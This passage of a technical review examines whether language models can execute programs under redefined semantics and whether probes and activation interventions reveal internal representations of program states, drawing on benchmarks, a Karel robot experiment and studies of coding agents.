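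Gemini's 26% understates how much it got right, because one wrong value fails a whole program and these programs can have dozens of variables. On average, it gave correct final values for 53% of the variables in a generated program with exchanged meanings, compared with 94% under the usual rules. For all three models tested on this set, the number of assignments executed was generally among the best predictors of failure, which suggests they lost track of the state. Length and changed rules both reduce accuracy, and the combined score does not show how much each contributes to a given failure.

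The hardest task asked for the complete execution trace of a human-written program, meaning every rule in order and the state after each one. Only four of the 11 models got any traces entirely right. Gemini's best score was 35%, under the small-step semantics with either exchanged meanings or new symbols, compared with 32% under the usual rules. Gemini's difficulty with this task clearly did not come from the changed rules. A trace also has to name each rule by its number and include every small step, so a model can work out what a program does and still fail.

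### Predicting whether a program is valid

Since those tasks demand long and exact answers, some failures may come from the answer format rather than from misunderstanding the rules. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) introduces PrEx, a task that requires a shorter answer. The model gets the same language and rules and must predict whether a program runs to the end or stops with an error. If the program stops, the model must also name the rule that covers the error.

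They started with 491 of the valid programs from PLSemanticsBench and made five faulty copies of each. One copy has a `break` outside any loop, one a `continue` outside any loop, one a division by zero, one a remainder after division by zero, and one an undeclared variable. That makes 2,946 programs, of which one sixth are valid, so a model that always answered "valid" would score about 17%. The tests covered only models with publicly available weights. These are some of the results on human-written programs with K rules, in percent:

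| Model | Usual rules | Exchanged meanings | New symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 99 | 77 | 98 |
| Ministral 3 14B, writing out its reasoning | 99 | 79 | 91 |
| Ministral 3 14B, answering directly | 90 | 75 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, writing out its reasoning | 99 | 81 | 72 |

Scores were again highest under the usual rules, so shortening the answer did not remove the effect. But new symbols now lowered scores more than exchanged meanings did, the reverse of the earlier result. Across all models and both notations, the median loss was 32 points with new symbols and 19 points with exchanged meanings.

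The choice of errors probably explains the reversal. The exchange does not change `break` and `continue`, so a model can still spot them outside a loop without learning anything new. With new symbols, it has to learn from the rules which symbol stands for `break`. Marinov and colleagues report that new symbols made the `break` and `continue` errors harder to identify than the other three.

For the same reason, the scores with exchanged meanings are weaker evidence of rule-following than they look. A model that ignores the exchange can still recognise a misplaced `break` or `continue`, an undeclared variable and a remainder by zero, because the exchange affects none of them. It will miss the divisions by zero, which now look like harmless multiplications such as `3045 * 0`. If it also judges the valid programs correctly, it will score five sixths, or 83%. The best models scored 77 to 81%,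 so these scores alone do not show that any of them followed the exchanged rules. Marinov and colleagues also found that models identified fewer divisions by zero under the exchange.

Some of the remaining errors concern labels rather than meaning. In one five-line program, the distilled Qwen model correctly identified a remainder by zero but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23, so its answer counted as wrong. Its score fell more on the generated programs, from 89% under the usual rules to 58% with exchanged meanings and 68% with new symbols.

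### What a failure implies about the real rules

Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that current models often rely on associations learned in training instead of the rules in the prompt, and their results support this for most of the models they tested. This doesn't imply that the models failed to learn what ordinary programs do. The distilled Qwen model got 84% of the human-written programs right without any formal rules, so it had learned the usual meanings well enough to execute most short programs. When the meanings changed, it gave wrong answers because it still relied on the usual ones.

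The test measures whether a system can adopt new semantics from a description, and a system can have the old semantics exactly right without that ability. For example, an ordinary C compiler given a program with exchanged symbols and a page of rules redefining them would ignore the rules and compile the program as usual. It would fail almost every exchanged program, even though it implements the real semantics of C. Programmers would presumably slip back to the usual meanings at times too, but neither study includes a human baseline.

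Success on this test is more informative than failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 97% of the short programs with exchanged operator meanings when given K rules, and 98% when given small-step rules. The programs also had random variable names, so it is hard to see how recalling similar code could have given the right values. This is good evidence that the model could apply stated rules in short programs. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers, whereas perplexity measures immediate predictions. The models that answered directly got at most 6% right with exchanged meanings, but they also got only 24 to 33% right under the usual rules.

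Even a perfect score would not show that a model can learn an unfamiliar operation from its formal definition, because neither change introduces a new operation. A model can pass by translating the program back into ordinary C, turning each `+` into `-` and so on, and then executing it with what it already knows. This method is legitimate and requires the model to use the rules, but it shows only that the model can apply new labels to familiar operations.

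Real programs sometimes require the same kind of adjustment, because Python, C++ and several other languages let programmers redefine operators for their own data types. Thimmaiah and colleagues give the example of a Python class in which `+` subtracts, so that adding 3 to 10 gives 7. A model that cannot override the usual meaning of `+` would therefore get some valid Python programs wrong, although definitions like this one are rare.

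The newest models tested in PLSemanticsBench are GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. No one seems to have published a rerun on the much stronger models released in late 2026, so the low scores on long programs may be out of date.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma, March 2026) instead uses languages whose operations are unfamiliar. It sets 80 programming problems in five esoteric languages, which people mostly invent as jokes or puzzles. The best models solved all the problems in Python or JavaScript, but only 0 to 11% in the esoteric languages. Python has between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many public GitHub repositories as these languages, so models have had little chance to learn typical programs in them.

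The languages differ in difficulty as well as rarity. One of the five, Brainfuck, has eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change one cell by 1 at a time, so even adding two numbers takes a loop. A model could know what all eight commands do and still fail to write a long program with them, as many good programmers would. The large gap in scores therefore reflects both unfamiliar rules and a much harder programming task.

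## Probing a model's internal states for program states

A model's answers and probabilities are indirect evidence about its internal states. Researchers can look for the program state itself with probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact about a program's execution, such as the value of a variable, from the model's activations.

### How to train a probe

A transformer processes text in layers. For every token it keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, which each layer updates. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

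Suppose we want to know whether a model keeps track of `x` in the three-line program from the first section. If `x` starts at 2, its value after the second line is 6. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on many programs of this kind and save its hidden state at the end of the second line.
2. Execute the same programs with an interpreter and record the true value of `x` at that point.
3. Train a probe to predict the recorded values from the saved hidden states, leaving the model itself unchanged.
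4. Test the probe on programs that it did not train on.
5. Check that the model did the work of finding the value, and not the probe.

The simplest probe is linear. It computes

$$p(\text{value} \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where h is the hidden state, W and b are numbers learned in the third step, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. A linear probe can only weigh and add up the entries of h. Probes with one or more hidden layers of their own can compute more complicated functions.

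The fifth step is the difficult one because the hidden state might contain only a record of the text: `x` starts at 2, the first line adds 3, and so on. A powerful probe could learn from its labels how to execute such records, and would then predict 6 although the model never computed it. More generally, Hewitt and Liang (2019) state in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from a hidden state that preserves all of the input.

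### A model trained on robot programs

The robot experiment by Jin and Rinard follows this procedure with a model trained for the purpose. The programs are written in a reduced version of Karel, a language Stanford uses to teach programming. They control a robot on an 8-by-8 grid, where some squares have obstacles or markers. The five commands are `move`, `turnRight`, `turnLeft`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`.

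Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands. They ran each one on five random grids and wrote out the five grids before and after the run, followed by the program. The text includes the first and last states of every run, but none in between. They trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch on this text, solely to predict the next token.

Because the grids come first, a model that has learned what the commands do can narrow down which program will follow. In ordinary code, knowing the semantics helps predict only a small share of tokens, but here it helps predict every command in the program.

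To test the model, the researchers gave it 10,000 new sets of grids and let it write a program for each, always taking the most probable command. A program counted as correct if it turned all five starting grids into the matching final grids. Training went through three phases:

| Part of training | Correct programs | Perplexity on the reference programs | Programs the model wrote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
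| First half | about 10% | levels off early | often highly repetitive |
| Third quarter | from 10% to 25% | falls | much more varied |
| Last quarter | from 25% to over 90% | keeps falling at the same rate | about as varied as before |

About a fifth of the way through training, the model answered every set of grids with nine `pickMarker` commands. By the end, 92.4% of its programs were correct.

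One reason perplexity missed the final jump is that it measures only how well the model predicts the reference program, while other programs may do the same thing. For instance, three right turns equal one left turn. Late in training, the model's programs were on average shorter than the reference programs, even as a growing share of them were correct. How well the model predicted the references therefore reflected only part of its ability at the task.

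### What the probes found

Every 4,000 training steps, Jin and Rinard had the model write programs and saved its hidden states, averaged over its layers. Their probes predicted the direction the robot faced, its position relative to its starting square, and whether an obstacle was directly ahead. The score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies. Each hidden state was taken just before the model wrote a command, but the "current" robot state is the one that command produces, so even a probe for the current state predicts one command ahead.

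This table gives the scores at the end of training, in percent. The last row is a baseline that takes the true current state as input and predicts that nothing will change.

| Probe | Current state | One command later | Two commands later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Repeating the true current state | 100.0 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

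Jin and Rinard conclude that the model encodes states of a program it has not yet written. The evidence is thin, because only the largest probe beats the baseline, and only by 1.7 points when predicting the state two commands ahead. But the baseline is hard to beat, since it is given the exact current state and the probes are not. The probes' accuracy also falls more slowly than the baseline's as they predict further ahead.

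Over the second half of training, the probes' scores for the current state rose together with the share of correct programs. The correlations were 0.95 for the linear probe, 0.94 with one hidden layer and 0.91 with two. Model size might explain such correlations between finished models, but it cannot explain these because there was only one model. However, each correlation is based on about ten snapshots of a single training run, during which many things improved at once, so it does not establish that the model used the states to write correct programs.

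The model seems to have computed at least some of the states instead of recalling them from its training text. It had never seen the final grid of a program with fewer than six commands, yet the largest probe read the robot's direction correctly 87 to 89% of the time after one to five commands, about as often as after six (88%). The linear probe's accuracy did rise from 52% after five commands to 60% after six, so the model probably recalled some states. For the robot's position, the largest probe's accuracy fell from 93% after one command to 63% after eight, as one would expect if errors built up during step-by-step execution.

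### Giving the commands new meanings

None of this rules out that the probe learned to execute programs from a record of the text in the hidden states. Jin and Rinard tested that possibility by changing the meanings of the commands. They re-executed the same programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the resulting program states from the original hidden states.

If the hidden states contain only a record of the grids and commands, a new probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old probe learned the original ones. If they contain the robot's actual state, the new meanings are harder to learn, because the probe has to compute the new state from the original one. A drop in accuracy is therefore evidence that the model represents the original meanings.

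The researchers tried two sets of new meanings:

| Command | Turns exchanged | All commands changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `move` | move | turn left |
| `turnRight` | turn left | move |
| `turnLeft` | turn right | turn right |
| `putMarker` | put marker | turn left |
| `pickMarker` | pick marker | turn right |

If a robot faces north with no obstacles nearby and runs the program `move`, `turnRight`, `move` under the original meanings, it ends one square north and one square east of its start, facing east. With the meanings of the two turns exchanged, it ends one square north and one square west, facing west, which is the mirror image of the original result. With the meanings of all commands changed, it turns left, moves one square west and turns left again, so it ends one square west of its start, facing south.

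The scores for the current state were as follows, in percent, with the drop from the original in brackets (calculated before rounding):

| Probe | Original meanings | Turns exchanged | All commands changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 (5.9) | 53.1 (10.1) |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 (2.3) | 66.7 (12.4) |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 (1.7) | 76.1 (6.2) |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings, and Jin and Rinard reject the idea that the hidden states record only the text. However, the largest probe reached 80.6% on a mirrored language that the model had never encountered, so most of its original 82.3% is not evidence about the model. When all commands changed, its accuracy fell by only 3.2 points for the state one command earlier and 2.3 points for the state two commands earlier. The drops for those states and for the current one also did not reliably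 grow as the model got better at writing programs. The linear probe's drops are more convincing, although it is the least accurate of the three.

Neither set of new meanings is a perfect control. When all five commands change, four of them turn the robot, compared with two in the original language. A probe that works from a record has twice as many turns to follow, which may explain part of the drop. Swapping only the two turns avoids this problem, but a probe can then get the new state by mirroring the original one, which keeps the drop small even if the model represents the state.

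A further experiment weakens the evidence from exchanged turns. Jin and Rinard replaced the five final grids with empty ones and fed the model the reference programs, so that it had to follow a program from its starting grid alone. The drop for exchanged turns shrank to at most 0.7 points for any probe, while the drop for the current state with all commands changed was still 7 to 12.5 points. They point out that mirroring makes the exchanged turns a demanding comparison. The final grids may also have helped the original probes in the main experiment by showing where the robot really ended up. The model had never seen empty final grids in training, so this test involves a distribution shift.

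### Why random labels are not enough here

The older way to check a probe is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced for grammar. Their probes predicted each English word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of the language model ELMo. For the control, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of 45 labels, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can solve this task only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

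A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech but 92.8% on the control, for a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity to 16.6 and lowered the accuracy by 0.1 points. When probing for program states, a small gain in accuracy from a larger probe may likewise reflect only the probe's own ability to learn the task.

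Control tasks remain a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the internals of AI systems, describes low selectivity as a sign that a probe may be exploiting spurious features. But control tasks do not address the worry about Karel. Random labels for program states would leave no rules to learn, so a probe that had learned to execute a record of the commands would fail on them. It would then look highly selective, even though the probe, not the model, was computing the program states. Reassigning what the commands do keeps a rule for every command and the way commands combine, so a probe that executes records can still succeed.

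Researchers also dispute what a high score on a control task means. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompt-based probing method scored 74.5% on a part-of-speech control, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. By the usual standard, that would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper explains that hidden states can contain the information needed to solve a random task, such as each word's identity, so a high control score need not come from the probe.

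Researchers can also design a control to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a hidden state taken from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed just by recognising a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than their controls.

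### What the robot experiment leaves out

This version of Karel has no loops or conditions, so a model never has to predict which line runs next. Code World Model made errors in that prediction on long programs in Rahmani's tests. The probes also did not cover the markers, although two of the five commands affect only markers.

Even with these limits, the experiment is evidence against the claim that a model cannot learn any semantics from text. The model was trained to predict the next token, and its hidden states came to reflect program states that the text never showed. The experiment does not show that the same happens in models trained on ordinary code, which lacks sample inputs and outputs beside every program. Older probing work gives some reason to doubt that it does. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) reports a 2022 finding by Troshin and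 Chirkova that code models encoded syntax and names well but captured little about whether two programs compute the same thing.

### Probes of coding agents

Silva and colleagues studied much larger models working as coding agents on real software. A coding agent reads files, edits code and runs tests over many steps. They ran two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on 1,231 tasks from the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. With up to ten attempts per task, this produced 22,714 attempts with a median length of 52 steps. They trained linear probes to predict four properties of the current code, and got the true labels by checking the code and running the tests after each edit.

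The table gives each probe's AUC at its best layer. The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Property of the current code | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parses or compiles | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Passes the benchmark's tests | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
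| Fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Breaks a test that used to pass | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50. No task appeared in both the training and the test data. The scores for parsing on Verified were low because more than 92% of the code there parsed, so the probes had few broken examples to learn from. The signal was usually weakest in the first layer and strongest in the middle ones. Probes for correctness also worked on the benchmark they had not been trained on, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.78 at the best layer.

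These are strong results for linear probes, but the shuffled-label control checks only that the probes did not fit noise, not which information they used. Silva and colleagues note that the hidden state also carries information about the task and the conversation so far. The conversation includes the results of tests the agent has run, so a probe might detect that the agent has just read a success message. It might also detect that a task looks easy. Either would raise the AUC even if the hidden state did not represent what the code does.

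Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict properties of the code an agent would have written some number of steps later. For Laguna, the AUC for predicting whether the code would pass the tests fell from about 0.77 to 0.55 on Verified, and from 0.82 to 0.65 on Pro, as the probes predicted up to 25 steps ahead. At 50 steps it was about 0.52 on Verified and 0.60 on Pro. They conclude that agents anticipate the results of edits up to about 25 steps ahead.

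A simpler explanation accounts for at least part of this. The median attempt has only two edits, so the code is often unchanged 25 steps later, and a probe that detects the current state will often predict the later state correctly. For this reason, Jin and Rinard included a baseline that repeats the current state, but Silva and colleagues compared their forecasts only with chance. The weak signal that remains after 50 steps could also come from the probe detecting easy tasks.

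### Readable information that a model may not use

Even a perfect probe shows only that the hidden state contains the information. Suppose a probe reads `x` as 6 after the second line of the three-line program, but the model answers 7 for `z`, the result of using the old value of `x`. The hidden state contained the new value, but the later layers did not use it properly. A right answer would not show that the model used the new value either, because it might have reached the answer another way.

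To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change its activations and watch the output. In this example, they would alter the hidden state so that the probe reads 9 instead of 6. If the model uses this part of the hidden state as the value of `x`, its answer for `z` should change from 11 to 14. A random change of the same size should not have that effect. Jin and Rinard describe an experiment of this kind by Li and colleagues (2023) on a transformer trained on records of Othello games. After the researchers edited the board position encoded in its activations, the model's continuations fit the edited board. Jin and Rinard also call their own method an intervention, but it changes the meanings of commands for the probe, not the model's activations, so it does not test whether the model uses the information.

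Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, measured how far a probe's answers can diverge from a model's. Their prompts paired six names with six tasks, added some distracting text, and asked for the task belonging to one name. This is close to tracking variables. Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, answered wrongly in 272 of 400 trials at the end of its training. In 225 of those 272, a probe still found the right answer in the model's activations.

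A model can answer wrongly even when its output scores contain enough information to identify the right answer, so an error doesn't show that the model lost the information just before answering. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example in which a model chooses between answers A and B, always gives A a score of 0, and gives B a score of −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. The model answers A every time, although its score for B reveals the right answer exactly. They also trained separate classifiers on the final hidden state and on the model's output scores, and found no reliable advantage for the hidden state on the errors of the fully trained model.

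They then pushed the hidden state away from the model's answer and towards the probe's. This repaired 174 of 271 errors in the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, compared with 21 for a random push of the same size. On all trials, including those the model had got right, accuracy rose from 32% to 75%. Early in training, the same method lowered accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8%. In all such experiments, as Ravulapalli and Chadha caution, a push can change the output through a mechanism the model does not use on its own. A successful intervention therefore shows that the later layers respond to the change, but not that they normally rely on that information.

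A less invasive method moves a hidden state into another prompt without altering it. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B short Python programs whose answer was a single digit. They saved the hidden state at the end of the prompt after each layer and trained a linear probe to read the answer from it. They also inserted the same hidden state into a prompt that contained the question but not the program, and ran the model's remaining layers to see whether they produced the answer. On average, the first layer whose transplanted state let the model produce the answer came 10.7 layers after the first layer where the probe could read it, a gap of about 38% of the model's depth. Across 16 models, the gap ranged from 24% to 42% of the depth.

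The same method helps to explain why equivalent programs can get different answers. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska reported large drops after unrolling loops, but some of these probably came from counting programs that had no loop to unroll. Chen, Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by using matched pairs, in which a loop and a sequence of separate statements computed the same result. The probe could read the answer at about the same depth for both forms. The two forms diverged later, at the stage where the answer takes a form that the remaining layers can use, which a probe alone would have missed.

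### Moving a program's function and strategy between languages

Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) report the widest-ranging interventions on code so far in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*. They asked whether models store what a program computes separately from the language it is written in and from its strategy, which is either a loop or recursion (a function that calls itself).

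Every prompt described a task and ended with the same final instruction. After the model had processed the prompt, the researchers blocked its access to the description, so it had to write the program from the activations at the final instruction. They tested 26 models on 310 tasks, and the best coding models still solved a substantial share. That gave the researchers a small, fixed set of activations to edit.

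To change a Java program that adds a number's digits into one that multiplies them, researchers took prompts for both functions in other languages, averaged the activations for each function, and added the difference to the activations of the Java prompt. If the model represents the function separately from the language, it should then write a Java program that multiplies digits. They edited language and strategy the same way, and counted an edit as successful only if the program passed six unit tests and had the intended property.

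The edits worked in Qwen3.6-27B, RWKV-7 and two versions of Gemma 4, but failed in Pythia-6.9B, an older model with little training on code. Differences taken from other languages generally worked almost as well as those from the same language. Combining function and language edits could also make a model produce the right function in the right language from a prompt that named neither. Changing function, language and strategy at once was much harder. Random edits did not have these effects.

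Strategies did not transfer cleanly between programming languages. In one case, the researchers took the activations for an iterative Haskell program and used them to steer Gemma 4 31B as it wrote Java. When asked in words for iteration, the model wrote an ordinary `while` loop. With the Haskell activations, it wrote a helper function that called itself and carried a running total, a common way to repeat a step in Haskell, which has no loops. The activations therefore contained information about how Haskell programs iterate, not just a label for "iteration".

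In another test, the model read a program in one language, and the researchers moved the resulting activations into a prompt that asked for a different language and contained no example. They used only examples that the model could still reproduce correctly after they had blocked its access to them. With the transplant, 93% to 100% of the programs were correct, depending on the model. Without it, none were. The activations were not simply a copy of the text. When Gemma 4 31B could see an example in the requested language, it copied the example word for word in 39 of 40 cases. With transplanted activations, it never copied the example word for word, but 32 of its 40 programs were correct.

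Christensen and colleagues also tested whether an operation such as squaring or doubling, learned from some functions, could modify others. The test used different functions, languages and wordings from those used to compute the edit. The edits produced the right program in 111 of 160 cases with RWKV-7 and 48 of 160 with Gemma 4 31B. In 48 of RWKV-7's 49 failures, there were still signs of the intended operation, but in the wrong place.

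These experiments are more relevant to whether models sort programs by what they compute than to whether they track program states. The model wrote short programs on request and never had to work out a variable's value partway through a run. The main tests covered only four familiar functions of a number's digits, and used the same wording for the prompts that supplied an edit and the prompts that received it. When the wording differed, the edits worked less often, but still most of the time.

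A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. The same edits largely failed in Mistral-Small-3.2, but that model may store the information in a different place. Christensen and colleagues demonstrate this possibility with two small transformers trained on artificial text in which three "functions" appear in eight "languages". One could attend only to the last eight tokens, while the other could attend to the whole text. Both came within 0.001 nats per token of the lowest possible loss, yet combined function and language edits succeeded 99% of the time in the first model and 9% in the second. The second could always attend to the description, so it did not need to store a summary at the end of the prompt. Two models with nearly the same perplexity can therefore store information quite differently.
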